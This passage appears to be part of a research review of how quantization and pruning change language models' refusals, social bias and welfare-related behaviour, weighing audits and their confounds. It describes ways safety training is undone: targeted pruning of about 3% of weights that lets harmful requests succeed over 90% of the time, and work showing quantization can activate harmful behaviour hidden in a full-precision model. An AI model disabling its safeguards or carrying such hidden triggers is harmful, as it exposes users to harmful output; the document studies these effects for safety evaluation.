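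Measuring margins at the first token might predict these shifts more quickly than judging hundreds of replies. *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026), as summarized by Kaya, took this approach to compare real 4-bit error with random weight noise. The noise model predicted fewer changed decisions than the real error caused, and the refusals that flipped were the weakest ones in the original model. This fits the idea that real error has effects that random noise lacks, but a count of changed decisions doesn't show their net direction. The study also didn't test reversed or shuffled versions of the real error.

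Kaya measured activations along the refusal direction just before the model wrote its next token. A lower value should go with less refusal. In the forced start, the value was 0.80 lower in the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B than in the original, and 0.13 higher in its reversed control. In the free start, it was 0.13 higher in the 4-bit Llama and 0.13 lower in its reversed control. All four changes have the sign expected from the behavior.

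But the value also fell when behavior did not shift significantly. A Gaussian control lowered Qwen2.5-3B's value by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, and neither made the model significantly more compliant. In the free start, the default 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42, almost twice as much as in the forced start, again without a significant shift. Across 15 builds, the correlation between the change in this value and the change in compliance was −0.44, which is not significant.

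Activation shifts predicted behavior slightly better in Llama, with a correlation of −0.54 across 14 builds, but the largest behavioral shift didn't fit the pattern. Doubling the error made Llama refuse much more, while its activations moved 0.33 in the direction of less refusal. With a forced start, the ordinary 4-bit build's activations moved by +0.11, about as much as with a free start, and the rate of harmful replies didn't change.

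Splitting Qwen2.5-3B's movement into two parts, as before, suggests one reason for the poor match. Of the 0.80 movement, about 0.47 reverses when the error is reversed and 0.34 does not. If the first part grows in proportion to the error and the second in proportion to its square, the predicted changes are −0.32 at half the error and −2.27 at double, close to the measured −0.36 and −2.16. Random errors can also cause the kind of movement that does not reverse, and it makes up a large share of the total, so a lower value along the refusal direction is weak evidence that rounding has an effect random errors lack.

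The measurement also averages over all prompts, but only prompts with thin margins can change outcome. A build could shift the average a lot by affecting requests that the model still refuses by a wide margin, or it could change many close decisions while barely shifting the average.

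## What audits of quantized models find about refusal

Kaya used random controls to test three small models closely. Most other evidence comes from audits, in which researchers give the same harmful requests to a model and its quantized builds and compare the refusal rates. Audits cover many more models and formats but rarely include random controls. Their results also differ, with some builds losing most of their refusals and others refusing slightly more often than the original.

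### Missing refusals in builds that write well

In June 2026, Kadadekar reported the largest losses, after testing 51 combinations of six models (1.2 to 7.6 billion weights) and nine formats. Eleven of the combinations use AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits, and the rest are GGUF files with about 2.5 to 16 bits per weight. Each responded to 220 harmful prompts, including jailbreaks. Kadadekar measured the quality of their ordinary answers with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a text with that of a reference answer.

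In nine builds, BERTScore changed by less than 2 points while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. A developer who checked only text quality would probably have approved all nine.

These refusal counts come from a program that searches each reply for about 15 stock phrases. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a companion report on the same experiments, also includes a language model's verdicts on the replies.

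| Build | Refusals by phrase search | Refusals by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 93.6% → 25.5% | 100% → 55.7% |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 58.6% → 3.2% | 70.0% → 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 76.4% → 53.6% | 100% → 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Q4_K_M | 76.4% → 66.4% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | 93.6% → 36.8% | 100% → 97.7% |

The phrase search misses hedged refusals and some that use "I can't", so it counts a loss when a build still refuses but in words the search doesn't catch. For the 2-bit Llama-3.2-1B, almost all of the 57-point fall disappears when the judge labels the replies, although a judge can also mislabel garbled text as a refusal. The AWQ and GPTQ losses are mostly smaller under the judge's labels but still large. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge, relabeled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. All nine builds stayed in the same category under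 the new labels.

Q4_K_M preserved refusal much better. Across the six models, the largest change in judged refusal rate was a 2.73-point increase, in Phi-2. Kaya's Q4_K_M builds had no significant shift either.

### A change of program as well as precision

According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a widely used software library, while the baselines were GGUF files running in Ollama. This is a serious problem for the comparison because precision and software changed together, and Banterhearts acknowledges that the design can't separate their effects.

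Scores on ordinary tests suggest that the program had a large effect. Phi-2 answered 8.0% of a set of science questions correctly at 16 bits and 71.0% after GPTQ. Its Q4_K_M build, which ran in the same program as the baseline, scored 12.0%. Rounding can't add scientific knowledge to a model, so the GPTQ build must have answered in a form that the scoring software could read more easily. Banterhearts attributes this to GPTQ changing the format of the answers as a side effect. A simpler possibility is that the two programs presented the questions differently, for instance with different markers around the user's message.

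Such a difference could also affect refusal, because developers train chat models to refuse in a particular chat format. Running the unrounded weights in Transformers would show how much of the loss comes from rounding. Without that control, the figures of 12 to 68 points for AWQ and GPTQ are weak evidence about rounding. The Q4_K_M results are more reliable because the program stayed the same.

### Audits that found smaller or mixed changes

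Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a far more reassuring conclusion. They compared nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, 8 bits with GPTQ, and 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely tokens more often when it is raised. Six models jointly judged about 322,000 replies.

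At 4 bits, the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful reply) stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This model was also the weakest before rounding, so it may have had more refusals with thin margins. Higher temperatures made decisions much less stable in vulnerable models, even when the average attack success rate changed little. Rounding and temperature together mostly did no more harm than expected from their separate effects.

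*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, November 2026) found that Qwen3-4B's compliance with unsafe requests moved in both directions after quantization. The model fulfilled 14.7% of 300 unsafe requests at 16 bits and 13.3% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it fulfilled 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with simpler rounding. With 300 prompts, chance could account for a difference of about 6 points between two builds, so neither 4-bit result clearly differs from the original. The change was clearer for requests to deceive someone, where compliance rose from 42.7% to 53.7% under the simpler rounding.

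Agnihotri and colleagues ran another experiment on the same collection of unsafe requests, with a different judge and setup. The original model fulfilled 35.9% of 426 requests, and the 4-bit build fulfilled 44.1%. Rounding again raised the rate, but changing the judge and setup moved the baseline by 21 points, much more than rounding moved the rate in either experiment.

The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows how a broken model can look compliant. After 4-bit rounding, the share of requests that the judge marked as fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of highly repetitive replies also rose, from 3.1% to 42.0%. When asked for an insult, the model kept repeating sentences about "insinuating". Some of the replies to requests marked as fulfilled may have been useless.

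### When sampling or training changes too

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported some of the worst results in *Q-resafe*. They tested quantized versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, made with AWQ or one of three methods that involve further training. The original Llama gave harmful replies to 0.3% of the test requests, while its 4-bit AWQ version gave them to 42.4%.

Rounding explains only part of that gap. AWQ involves no further training, so Chen and colleagues tested it under altered sampling settings, which can weaken refusal on their own. At a temperature of 0.95, they report a rise from 29.8% to 42.4%. If 29.8% is the original model's rate under the same sampling, as it appears to be, AWQ accounts for about 13 points and sampling for the rest of the gap. The 8-bit build reached 39.1%, nearly as high as the 4-bit build, although 8-bit rounding hardly changed refusal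 rates in the audits that kept other conditions fixed.

The other three methods have the same problem. After training on only ten ordinary chat examples, the 4-bit Llama builds gave harmful replies to between 16.9 and 42.3% of requests, and the 8-bit builds to between 15.1 and 41.7%. Since halving the number of bits added less than 2 points for each method, the training probably caused most of the loss of refusals. With ten openly harmful examples instead, the 4-bit rates rose to between 71.2 and 85.3%.

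### The same method on the same model

The best way to compare audits is to find cases where two applied the same method to the same model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) provides two such cases. It measured the share of safe answers to English prompts from MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests.

| Model, quantized with AWQ | Larger loss, in points | Little change, in points |
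|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Banterhearts: refusals −22.7 | Kaya: compliance +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Banterhearts: refusals about −14 | *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*: safe answers +0.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Chen and colleagues: harmful replies +8.5 | *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*: safe answers +0.7 |

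Two AWQ builds of the same model can have different weights. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya used blocks of 64 weights, while the builds in Banterhearts used blocks of 128 and took their sample text from Wikipedia. Block size and sample text both affect the rounding errors, and changing those errors was enough to remove a shift in Kaya's experiments.

The prompts and starting rates also differed. According to the judge, Kadadekar's original Llama-3.2-3B refused everything, so its refusal rate could only fall. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the original complied with 45% of prompts, so its rate could move either way. The different starting rates make the disagreement harder to explain. An effect strong enough to overturn more than a fifth of the refusals in a model that refused everything should also overturn many close decisions, but Kaya's AWQ build shifted by only 1 point. Either the two builds had very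 different errors, or something besides rounding weakened the refusals in Kadadekar's test. The most obvious candidate is the switch from Ollama to Transformers.

The categories that judges use can also create an apparent loss of safety. In the same MultiJail test, another method, SmoothQuant, reduced Gemma-7B's share of safe answers from 92.9% to zero. The share of unsafe answers also fell to zero, because 99.8% of the replies had become invalid. Reporting only the safe answers would make this broken model appear to have become entirely unsafe.

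### The claim that rounding undoes safety training

Some researchers explain lost refusals as a return to an earlier stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text and only later train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If this later training moves each weight by much less than a grid step, rounding might erase the change and bring back the earlier model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes quantized models as reverting to unsafe behavior in this way.

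Support also comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information from a model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Wee and colleagues, reports that quantization could restore up to 83% of the information that unlearning had removed. Small changes to the weights can explain this if most weights round to the same values with and without the unlearning.

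Wee and colleagues' own results fit the idea less well. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3 before its later training and 62.6 after it. A model returning to its earlier state should score near 50.3, but simple rounding lowered the score to 37.5. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B scored 35.9 and 36.5 after rounding, although their earlier versions had scored 42.7 and 61.9. Since three quite different models scored within 2 points of one another, they were probably close to guessing. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity also rose from 7 to 118, so the rounding had badly damaged the model in general.

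### A counting argument

Even if most weights round to the same values as before safety training, the effect of the training can survive. Suppose safety training moves a weight by a small distance *d*, and the grid has steps of size *D*. A rounding boundary lies halfway between each pair of neighboring grid points. If the weight is equally likely to start anywhere between two boundaries, it crosses one with probability *d*/*D*. The rounded weight then moves by a full step, and otherwise it doesn't move at all. Its average movement is

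(*d*/*D*) × *D* + (1 − *d*/*D*) × 0 = *d*

Rounding therefore replaces many small movements with a few large ones and leaves the average the same.

For example, let *D* be 0.02, and suppose safety training moves each of a billion weights by 0.0002. About 990 million of them round to the same value as before the training, so the model seems to have returned almost completely to its earlier state. But the other 10 million move by 0.02 each, for a total of 200,000, which is the same as the total of a billion movements of 0.0002.

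The average effect on a refusal margin is also preserved, but with random variation. If every weight has a sensitivity of size *g*, the standard deviation is *g*√(*Nd*(*D* − *d*)), or about 63*g* here. If every movement pushed toward refusal, the total effect would be 200,000*g* and the variation would hardly matter, but many of the movements probably cancel each other out. If only a thousandth of the total remained, the effect would be 200*g*, give or take 63*g*, so safety training could have a noticeably stronger or weaker effect in a particular build.

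The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The starting position of a weight is unrelated to the grid.** If the weights lay exactly on grid points before safety training, every change of less than half a step would vanish. An attacker could exploit this by making only changes that never cross a boundary. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues from 2024 showing that quantization can activate harmful behavior hidden in the full-precision model.
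- **Both versions use the same grid.** Safety training may change the largest weight in a block and so the size of the steps. The average still survives if the rounding errors average zero, but there is more random variation.
- **Rounding takes no account of the model's activations.** AWQ and GPTQ both use sample text, so their errors may have some relation to the sensitivities.
- **The effects of the weights add up.** If a behavior depends on a precise combination of changes, keeping the average movement may not keep the behavior.

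By this argument, unlearning should also survive rounding on average, so the 83% recovery suggests that at least one assumption fails for unlearning. The last assumption is the most likely to fail, especially if unlearning makes very small changes to protect a model's other abilities. When *d* is ten times smaller, its total effect falls tenfold, but the random variation falls only about threefold. The random variation from rounding can therefore exceed the effect of a very small change, even if rounding doesn't favor the earlier model.

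### What the mixed signs imply

Rounding does not appear to restore the earlier model in general. If it did, refusals should fall in nearly every audit, and fall further on coarser grids. In Prasad and Pal's tests, most models were no more vulnerable at 4 bits. Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant with jailbreaks. In the tests Banterhearts describes, the judge found that Llama-3.2-3B still refused everything at about 2.5 bits per weight, where the rounding steps are much larger than at 4 bits.

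These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that quantization generally returns a model to how it behaved before safety training. They fit better with safety training that survives on average, plus errors that raise refusals in some builds and lower them in others. Undirected noise alone can cause a modest fall in refusals. But the mixed results can't rule out a weak tendency to revert that is hidden by differences between builds, or a strong one in a particular build.

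The weights offer a more direct test. Let *d*ᵢ be the change that safety training made to weight *i*, and *e*ᵢ the rounding error on the safety-trained weight. The ratio

Σ *e*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ *d*ᵢ²

is −1 if rounding exactly reverses the training and close to zero if the counting argument holds. With the numbers in the example, chance would typically move it by only about 0.001. Anyone with the weights from before safety training, after it and after rounding can calculate this without running the model.

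### Quantizing a model so that it keeps refusing

Quantization methods are usually designed to reproduce the original model's outputs on ordinary text, an objective that puts little weight on preserving refusals. Wee and colleagues changed this objective. Like AWQ, their method rescales the weights before rounding and adjusts the activations to match, but it also applies rotations. The choice of scaling and rotation determines where the rounding errors fall.

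They choose the scaling and rotation by minimizing

loss = distance from the safety-trained model − 0.75 × distance from the earlier model

Each distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first covers the 500 tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns the highest probabilities. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the safety-trained and earlier models differ most, because the effects of safety training are most likely to show there. The method requires both models and 128 samples of ordinary text, but no harmful requests. For Llama-2-7B it took about 26 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, the method it builds on.

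| SafetyBench score | Before safety training | After safety training | OSTQuant, 4 bits | New objective, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The new objective recovered about half of Llama-3.1-8B's loss, while perplexity rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41. The gains on the other two models were under 1 point. Even the larger gain may be partly luck, because Wee and colleagues compared several settings on the same benchmark, and nearby settings scored between 57.0 and 59.7. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, not whether it refuses a request. But the new objective did do better than the other methods on a separate jailbreak test of Qwen2-7B.

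Q-resafe instead repairs a model after quantization. Chen and colleagues use the original model to build training examples, then train the quantized model with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. To protect the model's other abilities, they update only the weights they identify as most important for safety. They report that this restored safety to about the original model's level with little loss of usefulness.

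Wee and colleagues object that such a repair needs extra data and loses some of quantization's efficiency because it mixes precisions. But the repair has the advantage of working directly on the model's answers to safety-related requests. Both methods can work whether or not rounding restores the earlier model, so their successes are not evidence that it does.

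## What quantization does to social bias and other value-laden answers

A quantized model that still refuses harmful requests may answer other questions differently. Its answers might, for instance, imply that an older person can't use a phone. Researchers test for such stereotypes with large sets of questions about social groups. One widely used set, BBQ, includes ambiguous questions about two people, where the text doesn't give enough information to answer. If the text says only that an old man and a young man are booking a taxi, the right answer to "Who struggles with the app?" is "unknown". The stereotyped answer is the old man, and the counter-stereotyped answer is the young man.

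### Many changed answers, little net change

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested ten chat models and 50 quantized versions of them, one 8-bit and four 4-bit per model, on BBQ and 12 other datasets. In nine of the datasets, the model chose from a list of answers. In the other four, it wrote freely, and Llama Guard 3 labeled the text safe or unsafe.

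Quantization significantly changed a dataset's overall bias score in 11.4% of comparisons, and the score rose about as often as it fell. Even where the score didn't change significantly, many individual answers changed. On BBQ and a word-association test, 13 to 14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, and in a set of longer conversations 21% did. The 21% is the least certain figure because it depends on labels from Llama Guard. In a check on three of the other datasets, a human labeler confirmed only 64% of the changes Llama Guard had detected and found changes in 12% of the pairs it had marked as unchanged.

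The overall score can also stay flat while scores for particular groups change. In one 4-bit build, the share of biased BBQ answers about short people fell by 14.1 percentage points, and in another, the share about men rose by 18.6 points. These are the most extreme results from many groups and builds, so chance probably explains part of their size. BBQ has only 64 questions about short people, so the first result is a net change of nine answers.

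### Testing whether uncertainty is the cause

Quantization was most likely to change answers the model was unsure about. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty on a scale from 0, where one option has all the probability, to 1, where all options are equally likely. On BBQ, 21% of answers with uncertainty above 0.66 changed, compared with 6% of those below 0.33. On StereoSet, where the model picks a sentence to continue a passage, the figures were 11% and 1%. Overall, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change.

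Thin margins would predict this, but rounding could also disturb a model most on the questions that make it uncertain. To separate the two explanations, Hua and colleagues changed how uncertain a model was before rounding the model. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B to prefer "unknown" to the stereotyped answer, which made it more certain, and another to spread its probability evenly between those two answers. Then they rounded both to 4 bits and tested them on BBQ questions not used in training. The more the training had raised uncertainty, the more answers changed.

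The experiment supports a causal link, though only in one very small model. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have changed more than the model's uncertainty. The experiment also doesn't show which way answers will shift, since an uncertain answer can change in either direction.

### Why a count of newly biased answers can mislead

Suppose a model gives unbiased answers to 800 questions and biased answers to 200. After quantization, 80 of the unbiased answers become biased and 80 of the biased ones become unbiased. Someone who tracks only the first 800 can truthfully report that 10% of previously unbiased answers are now biased, even though the model still gives 200 biased answers in total. Unbiased answers can only stay unbiased or become biased, so this count can show an increase in bias but not a decrease. Measuring the net change requires tracking the other 200 as well.

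Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three chat models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, five times each, at full precision and at four lower precisions. The table shows the share of questions for which a lower-precision version gave the stereotyped answer at least once, counting only questions for which the full-precision model never gave it.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
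|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 28% |

We can use their other figures to estimate how much answers shifted away from stereotypes. At 3 bits, the questions in the table added about 11 percentage points to the overall share of stereotyped answers, while the questions that had drawn stereotyped answers before subtracted about 4. The net rise of about 7 points matches the measured rise from 17.5% to 24.2%, so the shift away from stereotypes offset only part of the increase.

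Undirected noise could account for much of the increase in stereotyped answers after quantization. A stereotyped answer was about twice as likely to disappear as a non-stereotyped answer was to become stereotyped, but non-stereotyped answers were nearly five times as common to begin with, so more stereotyped answers appeared than disappeared.

Each BBQ question has three possible answers, so the counter-stereotyped share is what remains after subtracting the shares of the other two.

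| Answer | Full precision | 3 bits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 17.5% | 24.2% | +6.7 |
| Counter-stereotyped | 6.1% | 12.7% | +6.6 |
| Unknown | 76.4% | 63.1% | −13.3 |

In the 3-bit builds, the share of "unknown" answers fell by 13.3 points, or 17.4% of its original value. The lost answers were replaced almost evenly by stereotyped and non-stereotyped ones. Among answers that named one of the two people, the stereotyped share fell from 74% to 66%. Rath and Maliakkal interpret the drop in "unknown" answers as a return to stereotypes that the models had learned before their instruction training, but in that case most of the replacements should have been stereotyped.

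This helps reconcile the result with the flat scores that Hua and colleagues found. Their BBQ score amounts to the stereotyped share minus the counter-stereotyped share. For the models in the table, it would be 11.4 points before quantization and 11.5 after.

The two experiments also had very different baselines. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, the models gave "unknown" almost no probability, so they had few "unknown" answers to lose, and most changes must have been swaps between the two people. The scoring method may explain the difference, since Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, while Rath and Maliakkal had the models reply with a letter.

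### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests can miss stereotypes that a model brings up unprompted. Ferrara's QuantiBias benchmark tests for these with 320 open-ended prompts in eight languages. In one prompt, someone planning workshops in Lisbon and Havana asks whether to keep to a strict schedule. The 4-bit build of Qwen3.6-27B gave six neutral answers, while a 1-bit build said in one answer that work there is often slow and social by German or Dutch standards.

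Two models, Claude Sonnet-5 and Qwen3-8B, judged the answers separately. Qwen3-8B belongs to the same family as the model under test.

| Measured bits per weight | 16 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Correct on ambiguous BBQ questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Open-ended stereotypes, judged by Claude | not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
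| Open-ended stereotypes, judged by Qwen | not tested | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

Scores on the standard checks stay flat, while Claude finds stereotypes in about a quarter of the open-ended answers. The open-ended test has no full-precision baseline, so it can't show that quantization caused these stereotypes, and the original model may produce just as many. *StereoTales*, a study by the AI testing company Giskard, found that all 23 frontier models it examined produced harmful stereotypes when writing stories.

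The closest substitute for a baseline is a smaller test of five other model families, which starts at 8 bits. Between 8 and 2 bits, no family's rate changed by more than chance could explain.

Whether stereotypes appear to become more common at lower precision depends on which model labels the answers. The measured rate nearly doubles with Qwen as the judge but stays roughly flat with Claude. In a smaller comparison, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 85% of answers, while Qwen's labels were uncorrelated with either model's. Ferrara (2026) calls the idea that more compression brings more bias "the less certain claim" in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*.

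The best evidence for a rise in bias comes from CEB, a separate set of prompts that Ferrara also used. Between 5.2 and 2.8 bits, the share of continuations judged biased rose from 13.5% to 23.0% with Claude as the judge and from 3.5% to 21.9% with Qwen. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, also reports a small increase in stereotyped content in generative tasks, but otherwise little change in how models treat different groups.

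The overall rates in the table count changes in both directions, but Ferrara's list of examples covers only changes toward stereotyping. It contains 48 prompts on which all of the 4-bit build's answers were neutral and at least one of the 1-bit build's answers was stereotyped. There is no matching list of prompts that improved. Under a stricter rating, 10 of the 48 stereotyped answers had no biased content.

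Ferrara partly attributes the contrast between the stable checks and the open-ended answers to their margins. The margins should be wide for refusal and unbiased multiple-choice answers, which training directly rewards, and narrow for open-ended writing, where training seldom targets stereotypes.

The other part of the explanation concerns the sample text that many quantizers use to decide which weights to protect. Let *H*ⱼ measure how sharply the loss on that sample text rises when weight *j* moves, and let *g*ⱼ be the sensitivity of the stereotype margin to the same weight. If the quantizer allows each weight an error variance of *θ*/*H*ⱼ, where *θ* depends on the number of bits available, then

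variance of the change in margin = *θ* Σ *g*ⱼ²/*H*ⱼ

A weight that matters little for the sample text has a small *H*ⱼ and gets a large error, even if it strongly affects stereotypes. Using sample text about coding and everyday chat may therefore lead to large errors in weights that affect stereotypes.

Ferrara measured neither the margins nor the sensitivities. The main evidence offered for poor protection is the increase in open-ended bias, but that increase is uncertain, and it is also what the theory is supposed to explain. Even if the theory is right, it describes undirected noise, not a push toward stereotypes.

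### Leaving conversations and expressing frustration

In August 2026, an independent researcher tested whether quantization changes behavior that might be relevant to a model's welfare, without assuming that the model has experiences. The researcher preregistered the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

The main model tested was Qwen3-4B, quantized to 8, 4 and 3 bits with round-to-nearest. In 154 scenarios, the model could use a tool to end the conversation. In another 60, a user rejected its work six times in a row, and a larger model rated the tested model's frustration from 0 to 10. Each scenario ran ten times on each version of the model.

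Earlier results on quantization were mixed, so the experiment tested for either a rise or a fall in exits and distress. The main measure was how often the model left a conversation because it refused to continue or found the conversation aversive. At both 8 and 4 bits, this rate changed by about one percentage point or less, well within the range expected by chance. But the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 13 points or more, so it could have missed a moderate one. The researcher excluded the 3-bit version from the main analysis because rounding had badly damaged its language.

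As with bias, many individual answers changed even though the average stayed flat. At 4 bits, the model's usual choice between staying and leaving changed in 31.8% of scenarios, compared with 12.6% expected from random variation between runs. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the exit rate did rise by 6.1 points after simple 4-bit rounding, but it didn't change significantly with AWQ.

Frustration changed more consistently. Qwen3-4B's average frustration rating rose by 0.9 points at 4 bits, and the increase remained significant after adjusting for the length and repetitiveness of the replies. In a preregistered follow-up with escalating rejections, the rating rose by 1.36 points at 4 bits and hardly at all at 8 bits. The same adjustment cut the 4-bit increase to 0.61 points, which was no longer significant, so the judge may have been reacting partly to the style of the 4-bit replies.

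The follow-up also measured activations along a "distress direction", calculated much like the refusal direction. In its own conversations, the 4-bit build ended further toward distress than the original. When both processed identical text, the difference was about a quarter as large, and some random directions showed a difference at least that big. Most of the difference therefore appeared only when the conversation included the build's own earlier replies.

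### What few tests cover

Most of this evidence concerns stereotypes, and even that coverage is uneven. Hua and colleagues used only English prompts. Rath and Maliakkal left out BBQ's questions on disability, nationality, physical appearance and sexual orientation. The evidence on exits and frustration comes from only two small models.

None of these experiments measures whether quantization makes a model more likely to flatter users, hide its mistakes, take political sides or resist correction. They also don't compare quantization with random weight errors of the same size, so they can't show whether the fall in "unknown" answers or the rise in frustration is a directional shift in the strict sense.

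## Pruning

Rounding moves some weights up and others down, but pruning moves every weight it removes toward zero. Setting a weight *w* to zero gives it an error of exactly −*w*, as Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues note in *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026). By the first-order formula,

change in margin ≈ −Σ *g*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, summed over the removed weights

Removing a random share *p* of a model's weights has the same average effect on the margin, to first order, as multiplying every weight by 1 − *p*. Random pruning therefore amounts to uniform shrinkage plus noise. The shrinkage has a definite effect on each margin, but it doesn't always favor compliance. It lowers the margin on prompts where the weights mostly promote refusal and raises it where they mostly suppress refusal.

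### Ten small weights

Suppose a unit's largest weight is 0.5 and multiplies an input of 1. Ten other weights are 0.004 each, or 0.8% of the largest, and multiply inputs of 5. The output is

0.5 × 1 + 10 × 0.004 × 5 = 0.7

Removing the ten small weights lowers the output by 29%, to 0.5, although no weight changes by more than 0.004. The effects add up because all ten weights have the same sign, and so do their inputs. With random signs, removing the weights would typically change the output by only 0.06. If five of the weights were −0.004 instead, the ten contributions would cancel, and removing them all would not change the output.

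According to *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026), the weights that survive pruning in an image classifier may carry only a small part of a channel's original signal, so the channel's activations vary much less than before. The repair scales those weights up to reverse some of this shrinkage. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026) also corrects the average activation, which pruning can shift separately.

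### Three ways to choose the weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero without considering the inputs they multiply. This works badly in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight that multiplies one of them can have a large effect. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that a model with 175 billion weights kept its accuracy only when magnitude pruning removed no more than 10% of them, and that its accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

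*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu et al., 2023) introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, measured on sample text. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. This keeps each lost contribution small, but the score ignores signs, so many small losses can still add up, as in the example.

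SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to reproduce each layer's output on sample text. If the ten inputs in the example were always 5, raising the large weight from 0.5 to 0.7 would fully restore the output. The method leaves any error that the surviving inputs can't reproduce and any that doesn't show up in the sample text.

For refusals, the choice of sample text could matter a lot. Suppose the ten inputs are 5 on harmful requests and zero on ordinary text. With ordinary sample text, Wanda gives the weights on those inputs a score of zero and removes them first. SparseGPT measures no loss from removing them, so it makes no correction. Both methods leave the output unchanged on ordinary text and 0.2 too low on harmful requests.

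Wanda and SparseGPT do about equally well on ordinary tests. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B and measured an average accuracy of 56.2% with either method and 51.1% with magnitude pruning. The original model averaged 59.7%.

### Early results in both directions

Three studies from 2024 gave quite different impressions of how pruning affects safety. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for the parts of two Llama-2 chat models that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. These parts made up about 3% of the weights or, in a separate analysis, about 2.5% of the ranks (the simple components that add up to a weight matrix). Removing them raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90% but left the models mostly as capable as before.

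This shows how much damage a small, targeted change can do, but ordinary pruning doesn't target refusal. Targeted pruning can also make a model refuse more often. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that removing selected weights to improve safety raised refusals on one set of prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%.

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found in *Pruning for Protection* that even untargeted pruning could increase refusals. They pruned the attention layers of three chat models with Wanda and tested 225 harmful tasks in each of ten jailbreak templates. Llama-2's refusals increased by an average of 8.5% as pruning rose to 20% of the attention weights, but at 30% it refused less than the unpruned model. Mistral, which refused least before pruning, hardly changed.

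Hasan and colleagues suggest that moderate pruning helps a model generalize its safety training to unfamiliar prompts. Their other tests only weakly support this. With a different collection of harmful requests in the same templates, Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts before pruning and 5,706 at 20% pruning. An automated attack succeeded on 4 of 10 prompts before pruning, none at 30%, and 4 again at 40%. They report the result at 30% as significant (p = 0.03), but a two-sided exact test on those counts gives about 0.09.

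*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) compared pruning with quantization on eight aspects of trustworthiness, using three models and five compression methods. Rounding the weights to 4 bits preserved the original models' trustworthiness, but removing half the weights or rounding them to 3 bits significantly reduced it.

That comparison is useful for choosing a method, but the errors differ in size as well as in pattern. If the weights follow a bell curve, the typical error compared with the typical weight is roughly:

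| Change | Relative size of the error |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits, blocks of 64 | 0.5% |
| Rounding to 4 bits, blocks of 64 | 9% |
| Removing the smallest half | 27% |
| Removing a random half | 71% |

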